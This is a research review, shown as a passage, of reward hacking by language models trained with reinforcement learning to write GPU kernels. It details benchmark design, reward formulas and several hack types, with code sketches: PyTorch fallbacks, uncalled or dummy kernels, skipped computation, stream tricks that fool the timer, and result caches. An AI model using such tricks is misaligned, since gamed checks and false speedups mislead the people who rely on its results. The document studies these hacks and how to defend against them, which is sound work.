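# What open reinforcement-learning projects on GPU kernels show about reward hacking in mid-sized models

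## Kernel-writing tasks, speed rewards and the training method

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several operations fused together. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train open-weight language models, whose weights can be downloaded, to write kernels. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt on whether the code gives the right answer and how fast it runs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In several of these projects, the model found code that scored well but did little or none of the required computation, which is usually called reward hacking. These projects have produced public examples of reward hacking in mid-sized open models, meaning those with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters.

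### Kernels, CUDA and Triton

The GPU maker NVIDIA defines a kernel as a function that runs N times in parallel on N threads, rather than once like an ordinary function. Each thread typically handles one small piece of the data. Most machine-learning programmers never write a kernel and instead use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that experts have already tuned. In their survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue that kernel quality often determines a system's throughput and cost more than the hardware's peak speed does.

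The projects write kernels in either CUDA or Triton. CUDA extends C++ and requires the programmer to manage threads and the GPU's several levels of memory by hand. Triton is embedded in Python and works on blocks of data called tiles, so its compiler can handle much of the memory management and parallel scheduling. Kevin, CUDA-L1 and CUDA Agent use CUDA, while AutoTriton, TritonRL and Dr. Kernel use Triton. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose Triton for *Dr. Kernel* partly because current models handle it better and partly because a program can more easily check whether a Triton kernel has run.

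### KernelBench

The common yardstick is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks from a Stanford-led group. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, sort the tasks into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations. A good programmer can fuse these into one kernel and save trips to the GPU's slow main memory.
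- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as AlexNet and a small GPT.

Each task is a short Python file with a reference implementation, in a class called Model, and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. The language model has to return a class called ModelNew that gives the same outputs faster. The benchmark supplies no expert kernels to imitate. It also doesn't divide the tasks into training and test sets, so anyone who trains on it has to do that themselves. The Kevin group, for instance, trained on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2, and tested on 20 leftover tasks plus 80 new ones.

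In early 2025 this was hard for every model. Ouyang and colleagues found that the best reasoning models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks. They suspected a shortage of examples, since CUDA made up only 0.073% of a popular corpus of open-source code. Correctness is no longer much of an obstacle for frontier models. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 five tries per task and got a correct kernel on 98.4% of them. Under the usual protocol, those correct kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed, partly because the baseline was slow. When Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use the GPU's fast matrix hardware and tested on more varied inputs, the average fell to 0.88.

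### One task from prompt to reward

Task 19 in Level 1, for example, is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is about the simplest operation in a neural network, and the reference does it in one line, `torch.relu(x)`.

The prompt contains that reference, a worked example (adding two arrays with a CUDA kernel) and an instruction to write something faster. Prompts differ in how much PyTorch they allow in the answer. The original KernelBench prompt gives the model "complete freedom" over which operations to replace and lets it leave the others unchanged. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter prompt for its 32-billion-parameter model, forbidding PyTorch's ready-made layers apart from a few pieces needed for setup.

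A legitimate answer is a Python file that contains a few lines of CUDA as text. In this kernel, each thread reads one number, compares it with zero and writes the result. The file must also contain code that launches the kernel when the harness calls ModelNew.

The test harness, the program that produces the reward, then compiles the CUDA code. If the code compiles, the harness runs Model and ModelNew on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing a small numerical error (0.01 in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement). If the outputs agree, it runs each version three times to warm up the GPU, then times 100 more runs. The speedup is Model's average time divided by ModelNew's.

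Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five test inputs were enough. Of 100 generated kernels, 50 passed on all five inputs, and the same 50 passed on all of 100 inputs. The kernels that produced wrong values failed every time. This is decent evidence that the test catches accidental mistakes, but much weaker evidence about code that training has selected for passing the test. In the ReLU task, for example, the inputs are drawn from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so no number of inputs from that range could distinguish a ReLU kernel from a function that returns its input.

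The size of the input matters too. The original ReLU task took PyTorch 0.013 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, which is so short that the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could dominate the measurement. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision, enlarged the input to about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, which raised PyTorch's time to 6.97 milliseconds. A kernel that does the full computation has to read and write all of these numbers, which moves roughly 12.9 gigabytes. At the H100's peak memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes at least 3.8 milliseconds, so such a kernel can be at most about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. The lab recommends this kind of estimate as a check on suspicious results.

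Last comes the reward. Baronio and colleagues compute it like this:

S = 0.3 + (reference time ÷ kernel time) if the answer is correct, and S = 0 if it is not.

For the ReLU task, with no extra checks in place, the formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails to compile or gives wrong outputs | none | 0 |
| Genuine kernel at half PyTorch's speed | 0.5 | 0.8 |
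| Plain copy of the reference | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Genuine kernel at the H100's memory limit | about 1.8 | about 2.1 |
| Code that returns its input untouched, as GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhang and colleagues | 374 | about 374 |

As the third row shows, a plain copy earns 1.3, more than any genuine kernel that runs slower than PyTorch. In the first KernelBench tests, the median correct kernel was slower than PyTorch on Levels 1 and 3.

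Baronio and colleagues settled on the 0.3 bonus for correctness by trial and error. When they raised it to 1, the model concentrated on safe, correct kernels, and the reward levelled off and then fell. The reward also levelled off with no bonus. When they tried partial credit for code that only compiled or ran, the model wrote code that compiled but was often wrong.

Kevin's training gave the model four turns at each task, with feedback from the harness after each. The reward for a turn was its own score plus a discounted share of later scores (0.4 of the next, 0.16 of the one after, and so on). This was meant to credit a slow first draft that leads to a fast kernel, but the sum doesn't distinguish such a draft from a copy, which scores 1.3 at every turn where the model repeats it.

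### Group-relative training

A training method needs something to compare a score with, because a score of 1.3 may be the best the model can do on a hard task but mediocre on an easy one. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. Group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), does not use a second network for this. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, GRPO comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper and compares the model's answers to the same prompt with each other.

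For each task the model writes a group of answers. The harness scores them all, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An answer that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes each of its tokens (words or fragments of code) more likely, while a below-average answer becomes less likely. A larger advantage, positive or negative, produces a larger change. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Baronio and colleagues used groups of 16 answers when the model had one turn per task. In the four-turn version, they pooled all 64 answers to a task into one group.

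The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks where the answers' scores vary little. Some researchers therefore drop the division, although this weakens the signal from tasks where nearly every answer fails and a few succeed. Liu and colleagues use a variant without the division. They also leave an answer's own reward out of the average they compare it with, which gives a rare success a larger advantage.

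Two other settings, clipping and a drift penalty, limit how far the model can move. Clipping restricts how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any one token. The drift penalty, which standard versions of GRPO include, discourages the model from moving away from the original model. Baronio and colleagues set it to zero to let the model move freely, so nothing in Kevin's training objective favoured the original model's way of writing code. When training later became unstable, they tried switching the penalty on, but it slowed learning without making the model more stable, and they turned to other remedies.

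The advantage is calculated only from the scores in a group, so a copied reference and a real kernel that both score 1.3 in the same group get the same advantage.

### What counts as a reward hack

In this setting, a reward hack is code that earns reward under the test harness without doing what the task asks. The reported cases fall into four kinds, and the ReLU task can illustrate each.

A fallback hack appears to supply a custom kernel but leaves all the work, or the compute-heavy part of it, to PyTorch. In the most obvious version, ModelNew just calls PyTorch's ReLU. The uncalled kernel is slightly better disguised because the file contains a proper CUDA ReLU, though it never runs.

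In a timing hack, the code either does the work where the timer doesn't measure it or changes the timer. GPUs accept work in separate queues called streams, so the code can compute ReLU on one stream while the harness times another.

A problem-altering hack makes the task smaller or easier, for example by processing fewer than the 4,096 rows in the ReLU input.

Skipped computation means returning an answer without computing it, perhaps from a cache or through a branch that runs only when the harness is measuring. GPT-5.5's ReLU answer, for example, returned the input untouched if it had the exact shape of the test input, and otherwise ran a real kernel. An older variant relied on a bug in KernelBench's harness, which used to run the reference first. The model's code could then receive the block of memory that had held the reference's output, with the right answer still in it, so a kernel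 that did nothing could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed the bug by running the model's code first.

These definitions have blurry boundaries, which affects any count of hacks. Suppose a Level 2 task asks for a convolution followed by a ReLU, and the model writes a kernel for the ReLU but leaves the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues call this reward hacking and give it zero, while Liu and colleagues call it "lazy optimization" and treat it as a separate problem. The original KernelBench prompt allows it. In this report, it counts as a fallback hack only where the task demanded a full replacement.

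A huge speedup doesn't settle whether a kernel is a hack either. One Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, and several models wrote code that scales the rows and skips the zeros, a legitimate optimisation that gave a speedup of about 13 times. In three Level 2 tasks, the reference outputs zero for every input because its operations cancel. Code that simply returns zeros is fast and mathematically correct there, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the benchmark and exclude the tasks. Code tuned to one input shape is also legitimate, since KernelBench tasks call for kernels specialised to the given shapes.

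### Why speed rewards invite hacks

Two features of the set-up make hacking likely. The first is that the score has no fixed ceiling. A correct answer to a maths problem earns a fixed score, but a speedup is a ratio that grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero. Hardware limits how fast a real kernel can run, as the ReLU arithmetic shows, but Kevin's formula doesn't cap the score. One answer that fools the timer can therefore score a hundred times as much as any genuine answer in its group.

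The second is that a kernel task, unlike a maths problem, gives the model a correct answer. The PyTorch reference code specifies the task, and it is also the test of correctness and the speed baseline. Copying it takes almost no skill and reliably earns a middling score, on tasks where a real attempt often earns nothing.

A fix for timing tricks can leave copying in place. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3, mostly to keep outlier timings from destabilising training, and reward a correct answer with 1 plus the capped speedup. A timing trick can then earn at most 4, but a plain copy, with a speedup of 1, still earns 2, so the cap does not discourage copying. Discouraging it requires hack checks, which are rules, run-time tests or language-model judges that withhold reward from suspected hacks. Baronio and colleagues search the code for forbidden PyTorch calls and give zero reward when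 they find one. Liu and colleagues record which Triton kernels the GPU launches and reject an answer that launches none.

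## Which models produced which hacks

Among models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the well-documented cases are nearly all fallback hacks, in which PyTorch does the computation and the custom kernel is missing, unused or trivial. The best-documented timing and problem-altering hacks come from DeepSeek-V3, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained in *CUDA-L1*. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the largest mid-sized model here, so it is a mistake to cite their findings as the behaviour of small open models.

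The smaller models come from five kernel projects and one tutorial. The projects are Kevin, Dr. Kernel, *AUTOTRITON* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *DICE* (Bai, Kong and colleagues, 2026). *AUTOTRITON* and *TritonRL* each trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton. *DICE* trained diffusion language models to write CUDA. These models fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. The tutorial, Unsloth's *gpt-oss Reinforcement Learning*, is documentation for a training library, and its task is to write ordinary Python rather than GPU code.

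| Project | Date | Base model | Parameters | Hacks reported | How often | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, early runs | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | Copied, wrapped or inherited reference | "Frequent", no count | Excerpts of all three |
| Kevin, later runs | 2025 | QwQ-32B | 32B | Convolution left to PyTorch | No count | Description only |
| AutoTriton | 2025 | Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | 8B | Convolution left to PyTorch; uncalled kernel | About 10% of Level 1 answers launch no kernel | An example of each; the model |
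| TritonRL | 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 8B | No kernel; dummy kernel | Level 2 tasks solved drop from 77% to 23% under a stricter check | Two examples; code promised |
| Dr. Kernel | 2026 | Qwen3 base models | 8B and 14B | Uncalled kernel plus skipped computation | 14B model: 1.7% on Level 1, about 3% on Level 2 | Example, models, data, training code, harness |
| DICE | 2026 | SDAR-Chat | 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Uncalled kernels | 8B model: only on Level 3 | Examples; project page |
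| CUDA-L1 | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | Extra streams; reduced task sizes; cached results | Streams: 82 of 250; no count for the others | Excerpts of the timer and the cache |
| Unsloth tutorial (Python on a CPU) | 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 20B | Edited timer; cached results; outside libraries | No count | Notebook, but no hacked answers |

Each group counted something different, so the frequencies don't rank the models.

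### Three ways to hand in the reference

The simplest hacks come from Kevin's early experiments. Baronio and colleagues first tried small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It hacked frequently and failed to learn the task. They print three excerpts, all for ReLU and all shortened. In the first, the model just calls PyTorch:

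```python
class ModelReLU(Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        relu = torch.nn.ReLU()
        return relu(x)
```

In the second, simplified here, the model does attempt a CUDA kernel, but puts PyTorch behind it in case the attempt crashes:

```python
class ModelReLU(Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        try:
            return cuda_relu(x)   # the custom kernel
        except Exception:
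            print("Kernel failed, switching to PyTorch")
            return torch.relu(x)
```

Python runs the `except` part only if the code above it raises an error. A kernel that runs but returns wrong numbers still scores zero, but one that fails to compile now scores roughly the same as a plain copy instead of zero. The wrapper barely affects the score when the kernel works, so a reward like Kevin's favours adding it to every answer.

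This hack is weak evidence of intent, because programmers often write such fallbacks and the code openly prints a message that the kernel has failed. It still counts as a hack because the task was to supply a working kernel, and the harness rewarded an answer without one.

The third excerpt is less obvious:

```python
class ModelReLU(Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        ...  # CUDA implementation

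class ModelReLU(Model):  # Model is the reference implementation
    pass
```

Both classes have the same name, so Python keeps only the second. Its body is just `pass`, so it inherits everything from the reference and adds nothing. Anyone skimming the file sees a CUDA implementation at the top, but the harness compares the reference with itself.

Baronio and colleagues gave a score of zero to any answer containing `try`, `except` or `pass`, as they did for forbidden PyTorch calls. These rules can reject legitimate code, which may contain any of those words, and can also miss hacks. Python accepts a one-line docstring in place of `pass`, so a model could make that substitution and still use the inheritance trick. Baronio and colleagues don't report any model doing this.

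They give no rate for any of the three and don't say how many answers they inspected. Woo and colleagues nevertheless cite Kevin for the claim that such shortcuts are particularly prevalent in models of 8 billion parameters and below. Three excerpts and the word "frequent" are not enough evidence for that claim. The Kevin group also experimented with a 14-billion-parameter model and describe different problems with it. It overfitted to easy tasks, and its reasoning became drastically shorter when they penalised long answers.

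### Leaving the expensive part to PyTorch

Baronio and colleagues then moved to QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and still saw hacking on Level 2 tasks, where the goal is to fuse several operations. The model fused only operations that take little compute, such as ReLU or taking a maximum, and left the convolution in PyTorch. They describe this behavior but give no example.

AutoTriton's 8-billion-parameter model did the same thing, and Li, Wang and colleagues do print the code. The task is a convolution followed by ReLU and the addition of a bias. Simplified, the answer looks like this:

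```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.conv(x)                           # PyTorch
        return triton_relu_add_bias(x, self.bias)  # custom Triton kernel
```

The custom kernel here is real and it runs, but it does little of the computation. Liu and colleagues measured a similar answer, in which the model had replaced only a summation, and found that the model's kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time. In an answer with better fusion, the model's kernels took up 86.15%.

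Even that better answer left a convolution in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues point out that PyTorch runs convolutions through cuDNN, NVIDIA's heavily tuned library, and that their small models couldn't match it. A competent engineer might well leave the convolution there too. Kevin's stricter prompt forbids this, so QwQ-32B's answers were hacks. AutoTriton's prompt calls for "the same triton implementation" of the PyTorch code, but doesn't explicitly require moving everything into Triton.

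Woo and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They had each model answer every task ten times and counted the tasks with at least one correct answer, first with a loose check and then with a stricter one. The stricter check combines a program and a language-model judge. The program looks for calls to Triton kernels and flags reliance on PyTorch, and the judge, Qwen3-235B, compares the code with the task.

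| Model | Level 1, loose | Level 1, strict | Level 2, loose | Level 2, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, taught by gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 76% | 30% | 23% |

The drop from 94% to 1% probably shows how rarely AutoTriton replaced a whole Level 2 task, rather than that it faked nearly all its kernels. An answer that leaves one heavy operation in PyTorch can fail the strict check even if it has a genuine kernel for the rest. Models with no kernel training also fall steeply on Level 2.

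TritonRL's rows are more informative because Woo and colleagues used the strict check as part of the reward. The gap nearly closes on Level 1, but on Level 2 the version taught by DeepSeek-R1 still loses 54 points, so a model trained against a strict check can still rely on PyTorch when the tasks get harder. This may be partly because Woo and colleagues trained only on single-operation tasks by default.

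### Kernels that never run, or run for nothing

AutoTriton's reward is 1 if the answer passes the tests and a rule-based check accepts it as Triton code, and 0 otherwise. A Triton kernel carries the line `@triton.jit` above its definition, and a check for that line can confirm that a kernel exists. It can't confirm that anything calls it. The model found the gap, as in this simplified version of the printed example:

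```python
@triton.jit
def triton_relu_add_kernel(...):
    ...                       # a plausible kernel

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.conv(x)
        x = torch.relu(x)
        return x + self.bias  # PyTorch throughout
```

Li, Wang and colleagues counted the answers that lacked the `@triton.jit` line. On the 100 Level 1 tasks, they found 6 when they trained with the rule and 25 when they trained without it. The count leaves out answers that define a kernel but never call it, because those do contain the line. They say only that low-quality answers in general, including those with uncalled kernels, are highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated.

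Liu and colleagues later ran their kernel-launch check on the released AutoTriton model and found hacks in about 10% of Level 1 answers. That rate is compatible with Woo and colleagues' 30-point drop on the same level, because Liu and colleagues counted individual answers that launched no Triton kernel, while Woo and colleagues counted tasks on which none of ten answers passed a broader check.

The DICE models produce CUDA rather than Triton, but the hacks are close relatives. Bai and colleagues describe three kinds of what they call deceptive behaviour:

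- The file keeps the example kernel from the prompt, and PyTorch does the actual computation.
- The file has a valid custom kernel but lacks the code needed to launch it.
- The file has a custom kernel, but the `forward` function, which the harness runs, leaves it out.

"Deceptive" is a strong word for some of these answers, because a model could produce the second kind through incompetence if it writes a kernel and then makes a mistake in the code that launches it. Bai and colleagues found such answers in most of the models they tested, more often in weaker models and on harder tasks. Their own 8-billion-parameter model produced them only on Level 3.

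To fix this, they began reinforcement learning with a fill-in-the-blank stage. The model receives the surrounding Python, including the code that compiles and launches the kernel, and writes only the C++ core. It therefore can't leave the kernel uncalled, but it may still be able to fall back on PyTorch, since C++ code can call PyTorch's operators too.

Woo and colleagues show a version that is harder to catch, in which the kernel does run but contributes nothing. In outline:

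```python
def forward(self, a, b):
    c = torch.matmul(a, b)     # PyTorch does the multiplication
    return run_copy_kernel(c)  # a Triton kernel copies the result
```

This would pass Liu and colleagues' launch check, because the GPU does launch a Triton kernel. Their low hacking rates for Dr. Kernel therefore don't count any dummy kernels. Those rates were 1.7% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers on Level 1, and about 3% on Level 2 by the end of training. A later version of their reward partly guards against dummy kernels by adding a bonus for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. A copy kernel would usually get little of that bonus.

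The most elaborate hack from the mid-sized kernel projects is in *Dr. Kernel*. The task was layer normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate values. The answer contains a Triton kernel that nothing calls, and it also skips the real computation under certain conditions. The following sketch shows the pattern:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    if self.training:    # True by default
        return x         # skips the computation
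    return self.norm(x)  # PyTorch, not the Triton kernel
```

Every PyTorch module has a flag called `training`, because some layers behave differently while a network is learning. The flag is on by default. If the code skips a step when the flag is on, a harness that times it in this state records a large speedup because the code does almost no work. The trick works only if the correctness test misses the skipped step, for instance by running the code with the flag off. Liu and colleagues responded by running each answer in both states and rejecting it if neither run launches a Triton kernel.

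This hack goes beyond a plain fallback, which earns a speedup of about 1, because it raises the measured speed. The timer correctly measures the code that runs, so this isn't a timing hack in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues present it as a representative case. They don't name the model that wrote it, but the training run they plot beside it started from an 8-billion-parameter model.

### The leftover answer in KernelBench's memory

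The KernelBench bug could leave the reference's output in memory that the model's code then reused. Baronio and colleagues warn that a kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would also pass, because the rest of the memory would still hold the reference's answer.

A model could benefit from this without knowing about it. One common way to reserve memory for an output is to fill it with zeros, as the worked example in Kevin's prompt does. Another is `torch::empty`, which leaves the memory's existing contents in place and is a normal choice for a kernel that will overwrite all of them. Kevin uses it in one of the legitimate kernels that the paper highlights. With `torch::empty`, a kernel with an ordinary bug that left some of the output unwritten could pass by accident, and training would then reinforce the bug.

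Baronio and colleagues list this flaw among those they fixed in the benchmark and say that the fixes were crucial for limiting reward hacking, but none of their examples of hacked code uses it. Their paper is good evidence that the flaw existed, but it provides no evidence that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter model exploited it.

### Streams, smaller tasks and a cache in CUDA-L1

CUDA-L1, the source of the most cited number in this area, differed from Kevin in training as well as model size. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 2,105 working CUDA answers from six language models, then on its own successful answers, before starting reinforcement learning for speed. In that last stage, each prompt included earlier answers and their scores, and high-scoring answers were more likely to be chosen. A hacked answer that the harness had accepted could reappear as an example, and hacks could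 therefore spread through the prompts as well as through the reward.

The main hack exploited KernelBench's timer:

```python
start_event.record(original_model_stream)
model(*inputs)
end_event.record(original_model_stream)
torch.cuda.synchronize(device=device)
```

An event is a marker that a program places in one of the GPU's work queues, or streams. The GPU notes the time when it reaches the marker. Li, Sun and colleagues don't print one of the hacked answers, but the core of one could be as short as this:

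```python
side = torch.cuda.Stream()
with torch.cuda.stream(side):
    out = heavy_kernel(x)
return out
```

The two pieces of code interact as follows:

1. The harness places the start marker in the main stream.
2. It calls the model's code, which puts the heavy computation in a second stream. The call returns almost at once, because the GPU works through its streams in the background.
3. The harness places the end marker in the main stream. That stream has hardly any work in it, so the GPU reaches the marker and notes the time long before the second stream has finished.
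4. The last line makes the program wait for every stream. The computation finishes and the output is correct, but the end time is already fixed.

Li, Sun and colleagues found this hack in 82 of 250 generated answers (32.8%), and report that it produced an overall speedup of 18 times. After they repaired the timer and added other safeguards, the final CUDA-L1 model averaged a speedup of 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42. If the 18 is an average over all 250 answers, and the other 168 were about as fast as the final model's, then by a rough calculation the 82 hacked answers averaged nearly 50 times and account for most of the overall figure.

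Extra streams aren't suspicious in themselves. Programmers use them to run independent pieces of work side by side, so a rule against them would reject good code. The repair was to make the main stream wait for all the others before the harness places the end marker:

```python
for stream in custom_model_streams:
    custom_model_stream.wait_stream(stream)
end_event.record(custom_model_stream)
```

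CUDA-L1's reward procedure gives each answer a GPU to itself, measures it for 30 minutes, takes the median of seven averages, and repeats the test on a second GPU if the speedup is above 3. These steps protect against random error, but more careful measurement of this kind would not have helped against the stream trick, because the trick produces the same wrong reading every time, on any GPU.

In the second hack, the model wrote code that reduced quantities KernelBench tasks fix, such as the batch size and the number of input and output features. A smaller task runs faster, so the speedup rose without any optimisation. Li, Sun and colleagues don't say how often this happened or show the code, and they don't explain how the smaller task passed the correctness test, which should reject an output of the wrong shape. The model's answer may have included its own settings, since KernelBench's task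 files define the sizes and the input generator alongside the reference implementation.

The third hack was a cache, and here they do print the central lines:

```python
cache_key = x.data_ptr()
# Check if result is in cache
if cache_key in self.cache:
    return self.cache[cache_key]
```

`data_ptr()` gives the memory address of the input. The first time an input arrives, the code computes the result and stores it under that address. When another input arrives at the same address, the code returns the stored result without reading the input's values. A timer that runs the same input repeatedly will then mostly measure a lookup. KernelBench's usual warm-up runs cache the result before timing starts.

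A correctness test with fresh random inputs should expose this, because a new input at an old address gets the output for an earlier input. Li, Sun and colleagues say it usually would, but in a few cases the old output was close enough to the right one to fall within the permitted error. This could happen in a task that averages many random numbers, where the result barely changes between draws. They don't say how many answers used the cache or which tasks it worked on.

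The prompt they publish tells the model not to cache results or change the hyperparameters. They concluded that prompt instructions were not enough to prevent the stream hack and that the timer itself had to change.

### Timing hacks in mid-sized models

The closest mid-sized counterpart is Unsloth's tutorial, which trains gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Unsloth reports that the model edited the timing function to show that no time had passed, cached results, and used other libraries to do the work.

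The task is to write a matrix multiplication function in "only native Python code", according to the prompt reproduced in a set of study notes on the notebook, *Han 2025*. Unsloth calls the output "matrix multiplication kernels", but the function takes ordinary Python lists and runs on the CPU, not a GPU. The model didn't need to know about streams or GPU events to attack this timer. Its answer ran inside the same Python program as the harness, so code that could reach the harness's global variables could also replace the function that reads the clock.

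The notebook's reward strongly favors falsifying the clock reading. It compares the answer's speed with that of NumPy, a standard numerical library that runs mostly compiled code. An answer 100 times slower than NumPy loses 1 point and one 100 times faster gains 1 point, up to a limit of 10 either way. Pure Python is almost always slower than NumPy at multiplying large matrices, so even good honest answers lose points for speed, while a false clock reading can earn up to 10 points.

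According to *Han 2025*, the notebook already contains the countermeasures. It runs each answer without access to the harness's variables, rejects outside libraries, and overwrites a two-gigabyte block of memory between timings to clear the processor's caches. The evidence for the hacks is Unsloth's statement about its own runs. There's no particular reason to doubt it, but Unsloth doesn't publish the hacked answers, the logs, or a count, so nobody else can check how often the model did this or after how many steps.

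None of the five smaller-model kernel projects in the table reports a timing hack or a problem-altering hack. Most of the projects offered little reward for such hacks, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that models of this size can't find them. AutoTriton and DICE reward correctness alone, so a false speedup would have earned their models nothing. TritonRL caps the speedup it rewards at 2 times the reference, and Dr. Kernel caps it at 3. ByteDance's cudaLLM, another 8-billion-parameter model, provides no evidence either way, because according to Liu and colleagues its developers stopped short of full-scale reinforcement learning and reported only correctness.

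Kevin is the exception, because its reward for speed had no cap. Baronio and colleagues started from the same benchmark as CUDA-L1, and the repairs they list cover crashes, input sizes and the leftover answer in memory, but not streams. They therefore probably trained QwQ-32B with a timer that extra streams could fool. They report no case of the model doing this and don't say whether they checked for it.

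## What the models did before training and what training added

These models often left work to PyTorch even before anyone trained them to write kernels. Reinforcement learning made answers without a working kernel more common when the reward accepted them, but they stayed rare or took a form that the check missed when the reward rejected them. Most of the evidence comes from AutoTriton and TritonRL, which both have results from before and after training.

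Reinforcement learning of this kind works only on answers that the model itself produces, so a hack has to turn up by chance before training can strengthen it. The difference between what the models did before training and what training added is therefore one of degree. Here, a habit is a behaviour that is already common without kernel training, and a learned hack is one that becomes clearly more common because it earns reward.

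A model without kernel training may still have had plenty of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Since DeepSeek-R1, the major model families have routinely included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which could affect or mask any hacking that appears later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking in small models, uses two models from late 2024 to avoid this problem. The base models of AutoTriton and TritonRL both date from 2025, so their behavior could come from earlier rewards for other kinds of code.

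### AutoTriton's four counts

Li, Wang and colleagues counted the answers with no `@triton.jit` line, and so no Triton kernel, for four versions of the model. They used tasks from KernelBench Level 1 and from TritonBench-T, a set of 166 tasks based on PyTorch functions.

| Version | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no kernel training | 66 | 10 |
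| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no format rule | 18 | 25 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with format rule | 5 | 6 |

The base model's 66 is the largest number in the table, but it can't reflect a hack learned from kernel rewards, because the model had never received any. The base model passed the tests on only 3.6% of TritonBench-T tasks (6 of 166). If both figures describe the same answers, at least 60 of the 66 failed the tests and wouldn't have earned a reward. The prompt clearly asked for Triton and included a skeleton answer with the `@triton.jit` line already in place.

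The clearest sign of a learned hack in any of these projects is the rise in KernelBench answers without a Triton kernel, from 4 in 100 after fine-tuning to 25 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model could already use the format and normally did, but reinforcement learning rewarded any code that passed the tests, including plain PyTorch. With the format rule in the reward, the number ended at 6, so reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain the rise.

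The 25 is also well above the base model's 10, so training did more than bring back the old habit. The TritonBench-T result is less clear. The figure also rose there, from 4 to 18, but 18 is far below the original 66, so training may only have undone some of the fine-tuning.

The difference between 4 and 25 is more than four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in sampling the answers. Chance variation between training runs could still have affected it, because the paper describes only one run of each kind. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems with two small Qwen3 models, and shows that repeated runs of the same recipe could differ considerably in when hacking took over. A second AutoTriton run without the rule might have ended noticeably above or below 25.

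Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for Dr. Kernel by training a model without their hack check and leaving the other settings unchanged. They evaluated both models with the check on. For the model trained without the check, the share of genuine kernels at least as fast as PyTorch soon stopped rising. This fits with hacks crowding out honest answers, but it's less direct evidence than AutoTriton's count because it measures genuine performance rather than hacks.

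### Skipping the worked examples

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without first showing it examples of Triton code. The reward rose, but most answers eventually contained a kernel that the code never called.

The reward explains why this form prevailed. Under the format rule, an answer without a Triton kernel scored zero. An answer that relied on a real kernel usually scored zero too, because the base model could rarely write one that worked. The base model passed the tests on 10% of Level 1 tasks, compared with 29% after fine-tuning. Copying the reference and adding an uncalled kernel satisfied both the rule and the tests, and the kernel only had to look like Triton.

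This is probably a learned hack, though the evidence is weaker than for the 25. Li, Wang and colleagues say "the majority" without giving a number, and they don't say how often the base model wrote uncalled kernels. Their description is also slightly confusing, because they say these answers often broke Triton's basic syntax, which the format rule should have caught.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote enough working kernels for honest answers to compete for reward. But the finished AutoTriton model, which had both the fine-tuning and the format rule, still wrote some kernels that its code never called. These results support a weaker claim than the one AutoTriton concludes with, that fine-tuning is crucial for preventing reward hacking.

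### The TritonRL audit

The AutoTriton count can only find answers with no kernel at all. Woo and colleagues applied their stricter check to AutoTriton, their own models, and a range of models with no special kernel training. They call an answer valid if it contains a Triton kernel and passes the function check, which combines a program with a language-model judge.

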